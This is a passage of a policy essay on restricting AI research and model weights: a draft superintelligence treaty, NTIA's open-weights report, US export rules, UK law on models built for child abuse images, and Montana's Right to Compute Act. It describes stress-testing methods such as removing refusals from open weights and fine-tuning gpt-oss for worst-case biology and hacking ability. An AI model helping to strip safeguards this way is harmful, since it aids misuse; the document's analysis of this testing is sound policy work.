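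The restrictions would cover research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also cover the design of more efficient AI chips and ways to train a model on scattered computers, as Howard hoped volunteers would do. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted topics governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

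This means that the rules may restrict the hobbyist's ideas even though her computer is exempt. If she found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, she could not post it online. Each country would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of this kind and would have to stop them from spreading. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that countries might consider treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

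Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the rule that made nuclear weapons data secret from its creation, the old export controls on encryption, and a 1951 law that lets the US government keep patent applications secret. They point out that precedents show only that governments can impose such restrictions, not that the restrictions work. The record is discouraging, since the US government failed to stop either the hydrogen bomb article or PGP. American courts would also be a serious obstacle, because a research paper is plainly speech, whether or not they decide that model weights are.

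The case for secrecy is nevertheless stronger here than it was for the atomic bomb, because anyone could immediately use a published method for training a dangerous model on a home computer. But outsiders could not judge whether a suppressed discovery was that dangerous. Independent researchers might also be unable to publish evidence that the treaty's limits had become too loose, if that evidence was a training method that needed less computing power.

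To enforce the rules, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Governments would need to watch far fewer people than if they monitored every computer, but would supervise them much more closely.

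### Who would know, and who would check the inspectors

Under a licensing scheme, the company would know most about its model, followed by the regulator and the outside testers. The public would learn what these three chose or had to publish. Anderljung and colleagues left open which agency should issue licences and which institutions should oversee that agency, so their plan does not guarantee accountability. In a democracy, a legislature could add accountability, for example by requiring the agency to publish reasons for its decisions and letting applicants challenge them in court.

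Howard expected open models to spread this knowledge, because anyone could examine them. But his proposals would not force companies to publish their best models. If the leading companies kept theirs closed, as most have, their staff would still know things that nobody else could check.

Under the treaty, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China. It could test new models, but the companies or countries that had trained them would decide who else got access. Other member states might receive a summary of the results. The public would get detailed information only if the body's director decided that releasing it might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Scher and colleagues want to protect trade secrets and dangerous details, but this rule would make secrecy the default.

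The same two governments would supervise the inspectors. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, which appoints and can dismiss the director. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the director could tighten the limits on training or research at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. A country could take a complaint to the council, but the draft provides no independent court. As a last resort, members could bomb a data centre to stop a forbidden project. They would have to explain the attack publicly, and the council would review it.

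Rivalry between the United States and China would provide some protection, because each would have its own inspectors and spies and a strong motive to expose the other's cheating. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad, and no confidentiality agreement could bind them. But under the draft's wording, a surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of every council member, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Rivalry would also do little to prevent overreach. If both governments found it convenient to ban a harmless line of research, or to harass the scientists who pursued it, neither would have much reason to object.

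Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that if nobody stops the race, a private company may build superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Much the same fear led Howard to the opposite conclusion. Their argument is convincing only if superintelligence is close and the treaty would prevent it. Even then, it justifies limits on training better than the secrecy around them. The drafters could let an independent court hear complaints, or publish test results unless there was a specific reason not to, without allowing anyone to train a larger model.

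## The 2024 US review of open weights and the evidence on misuse

While researchers were arguing about licences to build models, the US government considered the narrower question of whether to stop developers from publishing the weights of models they had already built. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and to recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models closely but not to restrict them yet.

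The President's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by automating cyberattacks. A model counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse such requests. NTIA noted that size was already a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the definition, but it did better on several tests than the older Llama 2 70B, which met it.

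### How much harm does release add?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. For example, a criminal who writes a fraudulent email with an open-weight model could perhaps have used a closed model or written the email himself. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other kinds of misuse, and found that it was not good enough to show how large the marginal risk was. Researchers who disagreed about the risk had often studied different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

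Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also sets out. Here is how the steps might apply to email fraud, using invented numbers.

1. *Specify the threat.* Criminals use a newly released open-weight model to write personal emails that trick people into sending money.
2. *Estimate the risk without the model.* Such emails would succeed 10,000 times a year even if the developer had kept the weights.
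3. *Examine the existing defences.* Spam filters and bank checks already stop most attempts, and the 10,000 are the ones that get through.
4. *Estimate the marginal risk.* After the release, criminals use the new model in 5,000 successful frauds. They would have committed 4,000 of these anyway with other tools, so the release adds 1,000.
5. *Ask how hard it is to defend against the addition.* Better spam filters could stop 400 of the extra frauds, which leaves 600.
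6. *State the assumptions and the uncertainty.* Nobody can observe what the criminals would have done without the model. If they would have committed between 3,500 and 4,500 of the frauds anyway, the release adds between 500 and 1,500 before the filters improve.

| Invented example | Frauds per year |
|---|---|
| Total without the release | 10,000 |
| Total with the release | 11,000 |
| Frauds that involve the new model | 5,000 |
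| Frauds that the release adds | 1,000 |
| Frauds that it adds once filters improve | 600 |

A newspaper could truthfully report that there were 11,000 frauds, or that criminals used the new model in 5,000 of them. The developer could not work out from either number how much harm it would have prevented by not releasing the weights.

Rare disasters are much harder to assess in this way. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. This adds 100 deaths a year on average, but most likely no such attack would happen for centuries. People could truthfully keep reporting that they had seen no evidence of marginal risk, even though the release was harmful on average.

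NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from models that anyone could already download. The last condition is sensible for a single decision, because restricting a new model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public, but it can mislead over many decisions. If each of ten releases raises the harm by 5% over the one before, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63%. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release one more.

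### The risks and benefits NTIA found

NTIA applied this test to several kinds of harm. It reported that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. Someone with good instructions would still need equipment, materials and practical skill. But NTIA thought later models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential data about such weapons or made them much better at multi-step reasoning.

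Among cyberattacks, NTIA expected open weights to add most to phishing, messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. It was unsure about more advanced attacks, because hackers already had free tools and might not think it worth rebuilding their methods around a language model.

The clearest harm was that offenders were already using open-weight image models to make sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented. A company that runs an image service can refuse such requests, but nobody can block them when offenders run the model on their own computers. These models were far too small to count as dual-use foundation models, so a restriction based on the President's definition would not have covered them.

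NTIA also worried that rival governments would adapt American open-weight models for their armies and intelligence services. They could download a finished model and avoid much of the computing that US chip export limits were meant to deny them. NTIA did not know how much this would help them compared with developing their own models.

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims about safety, which is the benefit most relevant to secrecy. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but not enough for a thorough audit, which also requires the training data and code. Universities and charities can study how models fail without asking a company's permission. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train, and hospitals and banks can use one without sending their data to anyone else.

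NTIA predicted that restrictions on publishing weights "would impede transparency into advanced AI models", to a degree that depended on the type of restriction. This gives official support to the critics' claim that fewer people will know what a model can do if fewer can examine it. However, NTIA based its findings largely on comments it received and talks with experts. It did not measure how much outsiders had learned from open models that they could not have learned from closed ones.

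### When NTIA would restrict

NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It added that a ban would stop some of the research needed to settle the question.

NTIA acknowledged that waiting for evidence has a drawback. Most researchers study models that developers have already released, so proof that a model is dangerous may come only after anyone can download it. NTIA proposed monitoring closed models, which were more advanced and so would show what open-weight models could do months or years later. It therefore wanted independent or government audits of the most capable closed models, compulsory where the law allowed, and access to some of them for independent researchers. Under this advice, leaving open weights unrestricted depended on making closed models less secret.

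For each danger, officials would choose signs to watch for, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. They could consider restricting models once the signs crossed their thresholds and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The strictest restriction NTIA described would bar all public access to the model. A less extreme one would forbid publishing the weights but let the public use the model online. The government could also order hosting sites to make sure they did not offer restricted weights.

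NTIA illustrated the process with a sample grid for weapons. The grid compares how much education a person would need to make the weapon with AI's help with how hard the materials are to get. If an average adult could make the weapon, the options include restricting models, however hard the materials are to get. If it takes a specialised doctorate, the agency would instead control the materials, take some other measure or do nothing. If a person with a master's degree could make it with materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the agency could restrict either the models or the materials. Restricting models here would mean limiting access to closed models as well as open weights.

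Publishing such a grid would let outsiders see what officials considered and whether they were consistent. But under the template, the agency that manages the risk makes the final choice, and NTIA asked for the results of pre-release testing to be public only "to the extent possible". An agency could therefore publish its grid but keep secret the tests that determined a model's place on it. NTIA also admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks.

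### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

Six months after NTIA's report, its parent department, Commerce, imposed the first US export control on AI models. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dealt mostly with chips but also covered the weights of some closed models. BIS feared that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

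The rule applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested for their licences. An exporter would need a licence to send such a model's weights abroad. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, officials would normally approve applications for 17 partner countries, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refuse all others. But companies based in the United States or a partner country could move weights without a licence unless the destination was under a US arms embargo, as China is. An American company could therefore install its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but probably could not give the weights to a Brazilian company.

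The rule exempted open-weight models because US export law does not cover published technology. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, as BIS explained in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). In practice, models were compared by the amount of computation used to train them. For example, if somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. A company that trained an open-weight model much further and kept the result closed could come under the rule again.

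Oddly, under this rule a developer that posted its weights online for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, needed no licence, while one that sent the same weights privately to a single Brazilian firm did. In the 1990s officials had treated posting encryption software on the internet as exporting it, but this rule exempted a model's weights once they were posted. The exemption was nevertheless consistent with NTIA's advice, and there is little point in controlling the export of something anyone can download. The control on unpublished weights also helped guard against theft by giving the government a say in where companies stored them.

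Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

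Formal repeal took much longer. BIS sent a replacement rule to White House reviewers in February 2026 and withdrew it in March (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the old rule was still legally in force. It also decided, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department disagreed, saying that it had merely told the public how it would use its discretion. It has since repealed the old rule, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It restores earlier licence requirements for chips and limits Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres,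 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

For about a year and a half, companies that exported weights depended on officials' promise not to apply a law that was still in effect, as Bernstein had with his encryption software. GAO's decision shows that officials can avoid scrutiny when they lift a restriction as well as when they impose one. Since BIS never enforced the control on weights, nobody can know whether it would have prevented any misuse.

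### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers have since produced some of the better evidence that NTIA had asked for. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could also be useful for making a biological weapon. In the summer of 2025, the researchers paid 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to spend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts.

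The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

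The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

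AI may still have made a difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. About 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

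The trial compared AI with the internet. Every model in it was closed, so it does not show what publishing a model's weights would add. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so the models resembled downloaded copies more closely than ordinary chatbots do. But nobody had fine-tuned them for the work, as someone with the weights could.

The trial also provides little evidence about other people or newer models. A trained biologist would have noticed many of the mistakes that misled the beginners. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. The models were those of mid-2025, and today's are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to fund the trial and advised on its design but had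 no authority over it.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. They described the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with open-weight models other companies had already released.

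Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This is close to what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. It also deals with NTIA's worry that evidence arrives too late, because a developer that attacks its own model before publishing can still decide not to release it. The study also looked at the marginal risk of one release, which Hong and colleagues did not.

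The weakness of OpenAI's study is that it measured the model's scores on tests, and the laboratory trial suggests that high scores may not translate into much practical help for beginners. The study could also have underestimated the risk, because published weights remain available for years and somebody may find a better way to train them than OpenAI's researchers knew in 2025. OpenAI also designed the test, interpreted the results and decided whether to release the weights. Because it did release them, outsiders can at least repeat the work and see whether they agree, which they couldn't have done otherwise.

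### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers cannot rely on trained refusals to protect published weights, since other people can remove the refusals. A more promising protection is to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest.

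The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted learning the missing biology when researchers trained them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about it. Protections that developers add after the main training were less than a tenth as durable. Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied in the request, so it would help less if the model could search the internet.

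These models were small, and a far more capable one might work out some of what the filter had removed. Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking. Most users would not notice if a developer left out a specialised area of virology, but writing secure software requires much the same knowledge as breaking into it.

A developer that filters its training data can at least publish the model's weights, so outsiders can study them and other companies can build on them. But the developer decides which subjects to remove, and unless it publishes the training data, outsiders have to use the model's answers to work out what is missing. A critic could reasonably ask the developer to publish a list of the subjects it removed.

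NTIA also recommended protections outside the model. A government can control the sale of dangerous materials, and companies can improve the filters that catch phishing emails. These measures work whichever model the attacker uses, and nobody can remove them by altering the weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best closed models are always ahead of open ones, officials have some time between when a new ability appears and when anyone can download it. NTIA called this the "policymaking runway" and advised the government to keep measuring it.

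The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones has become short. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated it at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average at about three months, and *Media Monitor* still described it as a few months in 2026, the year of the dispute over banning Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models. These estimates measure general ability, and the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill. An open model that matches last spring's best closed model on tests may also be less reliable in everyday use.

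NTIA's plan needs a gap of more than three months, because officials would have to notice a dangerous ability in a closed model, test it, compare it with their thresholds, write a rule and put it into force. NTIA took nine months to write its report, and the department took a year and a half to repeal a rule it had already stopped enforcing. With a three-month gap, the government would have to prepare its response before it knew which ability was involved.

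Because the gap is so short, a developer that withholds its weights may delay a dangerous ability by only a few months, unless competitors in other countries also withhold theirs. That delay can still give software companies time to repair flaws that a model has found before attackers can find them with a similar model, but it is much less useful to a laboratory that needs years to develop a vaccine.

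### Releasing weights in stages

Tiered release is an attempt to use this time. The developer gives the weights first to a few people who can test them, then to those who need them to prepare defences, and to everyone else only if nothing too alarming turns up. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 before publishing the full weights.

The case for staged release is that it lets outside researchers look for the model's worst abilities while most potential attackers have to wait, whereas a ban and immediate publication both treat the two groups alike. If the testers find something serious, the developer can still withhold the weights from the public, which would be impossible after full publication. NTIA listed staged release among the ways a government could restrict models without permanently banning their publication.

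However, the release stages may have to be too short to be very useful. NTIA quoted an estimate that research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months at each stage, and sometimes years. A competitor could publish something similar while the developer waited. Keeping weights within a large group is also harder than within a small one, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a more fundamental objection, that restriction pushes use into unsupervised settings. People whom a developer turns away can use an older model, a foreign one or a leaked copy, and run it where no company will notice what they are doing.

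How much a restriction matters depends on what other models the people refused access can get. If another open-weight model is nearly as good, the restriction prevents little, and the developer loses any chance it had of spotting misuse. If no comparable model is available, most of those people will have to use a weaker one, as the restriction's supporters intend. With a gap of a few months, a comparable model is more often available than not for ordinary abilities, but this may not be true of a rare and dangerous ability that only one developer's model has.

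Supervision is only an advantage if companies monitor how their models are used, and there is some evidence that they do catch people. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT, and that it could do this partly because they had to go through its service. The episode also shows that serious attackers sometimes choose a closed model even when open ones are available. A developer could therefore soften the objection by letting people who are refused the weights use the model online. They would have less reason to go elsewhere, though someone like Gladstein's dissident, who needs to keep her plans off a company's servers, would still have to find a model she could download.

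## Private possession and use: Britain's ban on models made for child abuse images and Montana's right to compute

To restrict a model that people have already downloaded, a government has to regulate what they may keep and run on their own computers. In 2026 the British Parliament passed a law making it a crime to possess an AI model built to produce sexual images of children. A year earlier, the US state of Montana passed a law that makes it harder for state and local officials to restrict private computing.

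### The British offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* forbids people to make or adapt "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The offence therefore covers a complete model, a small add-on file that changes what an ordinary model produces, and a website that runs an abusive model for its customers. The images include some drawings as well as images that look like photographs.

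The maximum penalty is five years in prison. In England and Wales, an offender sentenced to at least a year also goes on the sex offenders' register. Companies can commit the offence, and so can managers who knowingly allow it. British courts can try British citizens and companies for the same acts abroad.

An accused person can avoid conviction by proving that he received the model without asking for it and got rid of it within a reasonable time, or that he had no reason to suspect what it was. People who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime also have a defence, as do the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, which regulates online services. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know what a user had uploaded and removed the file promptly once it found out.

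A person who possesses such a model has no general defence of having a legitimate reason. The same Act allows that defence for another crime it creates in Scotland, possessing written instructions for making abuse images.

Parliament left it to ministers to decide when the offence takes effect. It was still not in force in late August 2026.

### The evidence for the ban

British law already banned making, possessing or sharing child abuse images, including those made with AI. According to a government factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the law did not cover the models used to make them. Offenders were taking ordinary image models, training them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models to other offenders.

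Most of the figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed. It assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, an increase of 26,385%, which implies about 13 the year before. It put 65% of the AI videos in its most severe category.

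AI material is still a small part of what the IWF finds. In November 2025 it had counted 426 AI-related reports that year, up from 199 in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. It confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material of all kinds in 2025. But each report refers to a webpage, which may contain many images, as DSIT's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains. (DSIT is the government's science and technology department.)

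These figures show rapid growth, but not how many images came from specially adapted models; some offenders may have used ordinary ones. The most direct evidence for banning the models themselves is an anonymous webpage the IWF found, with links to adapted models that could reproduce the likenesses of 128 named victims. Each copy of such a model lets its owner make new images of a real child. Before the ban, someone who sold only the models might have broken no law.

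The ban will be less effective if offenders can easily adapt a model themselves. The IWF found a guide to doing this in May 2023, and the Act extends an existing offence to cover possessing such guides.

Howard predicted that governments could not control the building of models without monitoring personal computers. Police can enforce the British ban without such monitoring, by looking for illegal models when they already have grounds to search a suspect's devices. The Act also lets border officers scan a traveller's phone or laptop if they reasonably suspect that it contains abuse images. The scan takes about 15 seconds and looks for images already in a police database, so it would not find a model or a new image made with one. The police will probably never discover many of the private copies.

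### Why testing a model can be a crime

British law also made it hard for honest people to test whether a model can produce abuse images, because a tester who asks for one and gets it may have committed a crime. In *AI imagery getting more 'extreme'*, the IWF (2025) described this as an obstacle to checking AI products properly.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, told Parliament in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies could not legally test their models for this ability, or ran a serious legal risk if they did. So they could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a repair had worked. The memorandum described the same problem with extreme pornography and with sexual images of adults made without their consent.

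AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that most companies had to use indirect and imperfect methods instead. For example, a company could check whether its filter blocks a written request without letting the model produce a picture. The company would then learn little about what people could do with the model if they downloaded it and ran it without the filter.

Publishing the weights could not solve this problem, because outsiders who downloaded the model were still not allowed to run the most informative test. Offenders were already breaking the law and could run it anyway, so they may have known more about what some models could do than the companies that built them. This is a strong example of a restriction that kept a capability secret, although the law restricted images rather than models and the secrecy was unintended.

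### Who may test, and who chooses them

The government's solution, in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself, is to let a Secretary of State (a senior minister) write regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. These testers could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a model to produce illegal images, or whether an ordinary model could produce them. The power has existed since 29 June 2026, but testers have no new protection until ministers have used it and authorised them.

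Ministers also choose the testers. In its announcement, DSIT named AI developers and child protection charities such as the IWF as likely testers, and AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees to cover the government's costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. The regulations can make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

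AISI and the Home Office will consult technology companies, charities, police and academics about the safety rules. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group of experts in AI and child safety will oversee the work. The group will protect sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking, and look after researchers who may find the work distressing.

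There are good reasons to keep the group of testers small. If anyone were allowed to test models, offenders would claim to be testing them, and each additional tester adds another place from which images could leak.

However, the arrangement gives ministers a lot of control over who can learn what a model does. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but neither votes on individual authorisations. The Home Office justified this by describing the choice of testers as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The Act does not require ministers to publish a list of testers or the test results, or to give reasons for rejecting an applicant. The regulations could add these requirements, and a rejected applicant could ask a court to review the decision.

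A charity could download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's help. To test a closed model, it would usually need that help, which the Act does not require developers to give. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the government wants testers to assess models before release. But a company that expects a bad result can refuse. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the measure but argued that testing should be compulsory.

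### A model built for a crime and a model usable for one

The British offence depends on what someone made or adapted a model to do, so a general image model does not become illegal merely because an offender could misuse it. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who improve a model's ability to make abuse images. But courts will apply the Act, which contains no exemption for developers as such.

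Some cases will be difficult. Suppose a man trains a general model to produce pornography of adults and removes its safeguards, and users discover that it also readily produces sexual images of children. He says he only wanted pictures of adults. Prosecutors would have to look at other evidence, such as the images he used for training, how he advertised the model and what he wrote to customers.

The Act deals differently with tools that make fake sexual images of adults, often called "nudification" apps. The table compares the two offences.

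| | Child abuse image tools | Fake intimate image tools |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering | Making, adapting, supplying or offering |
| Test of purpose | Someone made or adapted the tool for creating these images | A reasonable person would think someone made or supplied it for creating these images |
| Defence of taking precautions | No | Yes, if the person took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |
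| Maximum prison sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force in late August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets people keep a nudification tool on their own computers, but not make one or pass it on. The tool has some lawful uses, because adults can consent to nudified images of themselves, and a supplier who works hard to prevent abuse has a defence. A tool made for child abuse images has no lawful use for an ordinary owner, so a ban on private possession is much easier to justify.

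A ban based on purpose also applies to models of any size, including the small image models that the US definition of dual-use foundation models left out. So officials do not have to set a size threshold and keep revising it as smaller models improve.

If Parliament had banned every model that could produce abuse images, it might have prevented more crime, because offenders need a general model before they can adapt one. But the ban would also have taken image models away from law-abiding illustrators, film-makers and hobbyists. The government would probably have let some companies keep their models and offer them through filtered online services. Private users would then have depended on those companies, as Howard feared, and could no longer have examined the models themselves. Offenders who had already downloaded copies could have kept using them despite the ban.

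A government could also leave general models legal but require developers to take precautions. The defence for makers of nudification tools is similar, since it protects those who take reasonable steps to prevent abuse. For an open-weight model, the most useful precaution would probably be to keep certain images out of the training data, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did with documents on dangerous biology.

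The British approach would be harder to use against cyberattacks or biological weapons, because people with lawful and criminal purposes may want the same model. A law could ban a model that somebody had openly built to attack hospitals, but it would not cover the general models that most worry supporters of restrictions, because developers built those for lawful work.

### Montana's right to compute

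Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, limits government restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term includes hardware, software and machine learning. Any such restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest.

A court would therefore have to ask three questions about a restriction:

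1. Does it serve an interest of the highest importance in protecting the public?
2. Has the government shown that the restriction is necessary, because a milder measure would not work?
3. Does it restrict only as much computing as it needs to?

Montana's test closely resembles the strict scrutiny that Paradis wanted courts to apply to rules on language models, but nobody in Montana has to prove that a model's weights are speech. So a person who uses a model only to sort photographs has the same protection as one who publishes political satire.

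The Act gives four examples of a compelling interest, and others may qualify. The government may require a risk management policy for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, such as a power station. It may act against people who deceive or defraud the public, and it may protect people, especially children, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content. It may also deal with nuisances from data centres, such as noise.

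This gives supporters of private computing a useful rule, because officials must produce evidence before they restrict anyone and can't rely on vague fears about what AI might do. The drawback, which NTIA also faced, is that evidence of a rare but terrible danger may come too late. Montana's government would have to prove the danger even if the only way to get proof was to wait for an attack.

The Act is weaker than its name suggests. It is an ordinary statute, so Montana's legislators can amend it or override it with a later law. It also does not bind the federal government, so if Congress adopted a proposal to punish people for importing Chinese models, for example, the penalties would apply in Montana too. It also gives no one a right to a model that a company refuses to release, or to information about what that model can do. The Act may stop the state from adding to the secrecy around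 AI, but it does not limit what companies keep secret.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, produced a version of Montana's right-to-compute law for other states. In 2025 legislators introduced a similar bill in Ohio and a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire, but neither had become law by the end of that year. The New Hampshire proposal would have given stronger protection, because later legislators could not have repealed it by an ordinary vote. It was also harder to adopt, since an amendment there needs three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters.

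### The European exemption for personal use

The European Union's AI Act protects home users in a more limited way. It places duties on "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system, but exempts individuals who use one for a purely personal, non-professional activity. For example, a company that publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial, but someone who makes one to amuse friends at a birthday party has no such duty under the Act.

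The exemption ends when the activity becomes professional. It does not remove the duties of the company that supplied the system or create a right to possess a model. A member state's criminal law still applies at home, so private use is no defence for making child abuse images.

### A general image model at home

A man in Leeds who downloads a general image model to make posters for his band would not commit the new British offence by keeping it. The model might be able to produce abuse images, but nobody made or adapted it for that purpose. He would not need a licence, and no company would see his requests. He could also train the model further on photographs of his concerts, because the Act forbids adapting a model only when the purpose is to make abuse images.

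Suppose he then downloads an add-on advertised as producing a particular style of lighting, and later discovers that its maker designed it for abuse images. He asked for the file, so he could not use the defence for people who receive one without asking. He could still try to prove that he had no reason to suspect what it was. Once he knows, he should delete it quickly. The Ministry of Justice explains in its guidance on pornography offences, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that possession generally means having custody or control, including in an online account, and continues for as long as the person keeps the file. That guidance concerns images, but courts may well treat a model in the same way.

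Someone who used an unaltered general model to make a child abuse image would commit a crime under the older laws, even if they never showed it to anyone. The new offence would not apply, because they would not have adapted the model.

In Billings, Montana, he could also keep the general model. If the city banned all such models from private homes, he could challenge the ban under the Right to Compute Act. He would have a good chance of winning, because the city could target the abuse more narrowly, for instance by punishing people who make or share the images. A state ban on models built for child abuse images would probably survive, because it would serve a compelling interest without affecting his poster-making. However, the Act's example about synthetic content mentions people who distribute it, not people who keep a model at home, so the state's lawyers would have to rely on the list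 of examples being incomplete.

He might also want to check whether his model can produce abuse images before recommending it to a school. In Leeds, running the test would be legally risky unless a minister had authorised him. In Billings, the Right to Compute Act would not protect him either, because it covers only lawful uses, and US federal law on child abuse images has no general exception for researchers.

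## Claude Mythos Preview: a model released only to chosen organisations

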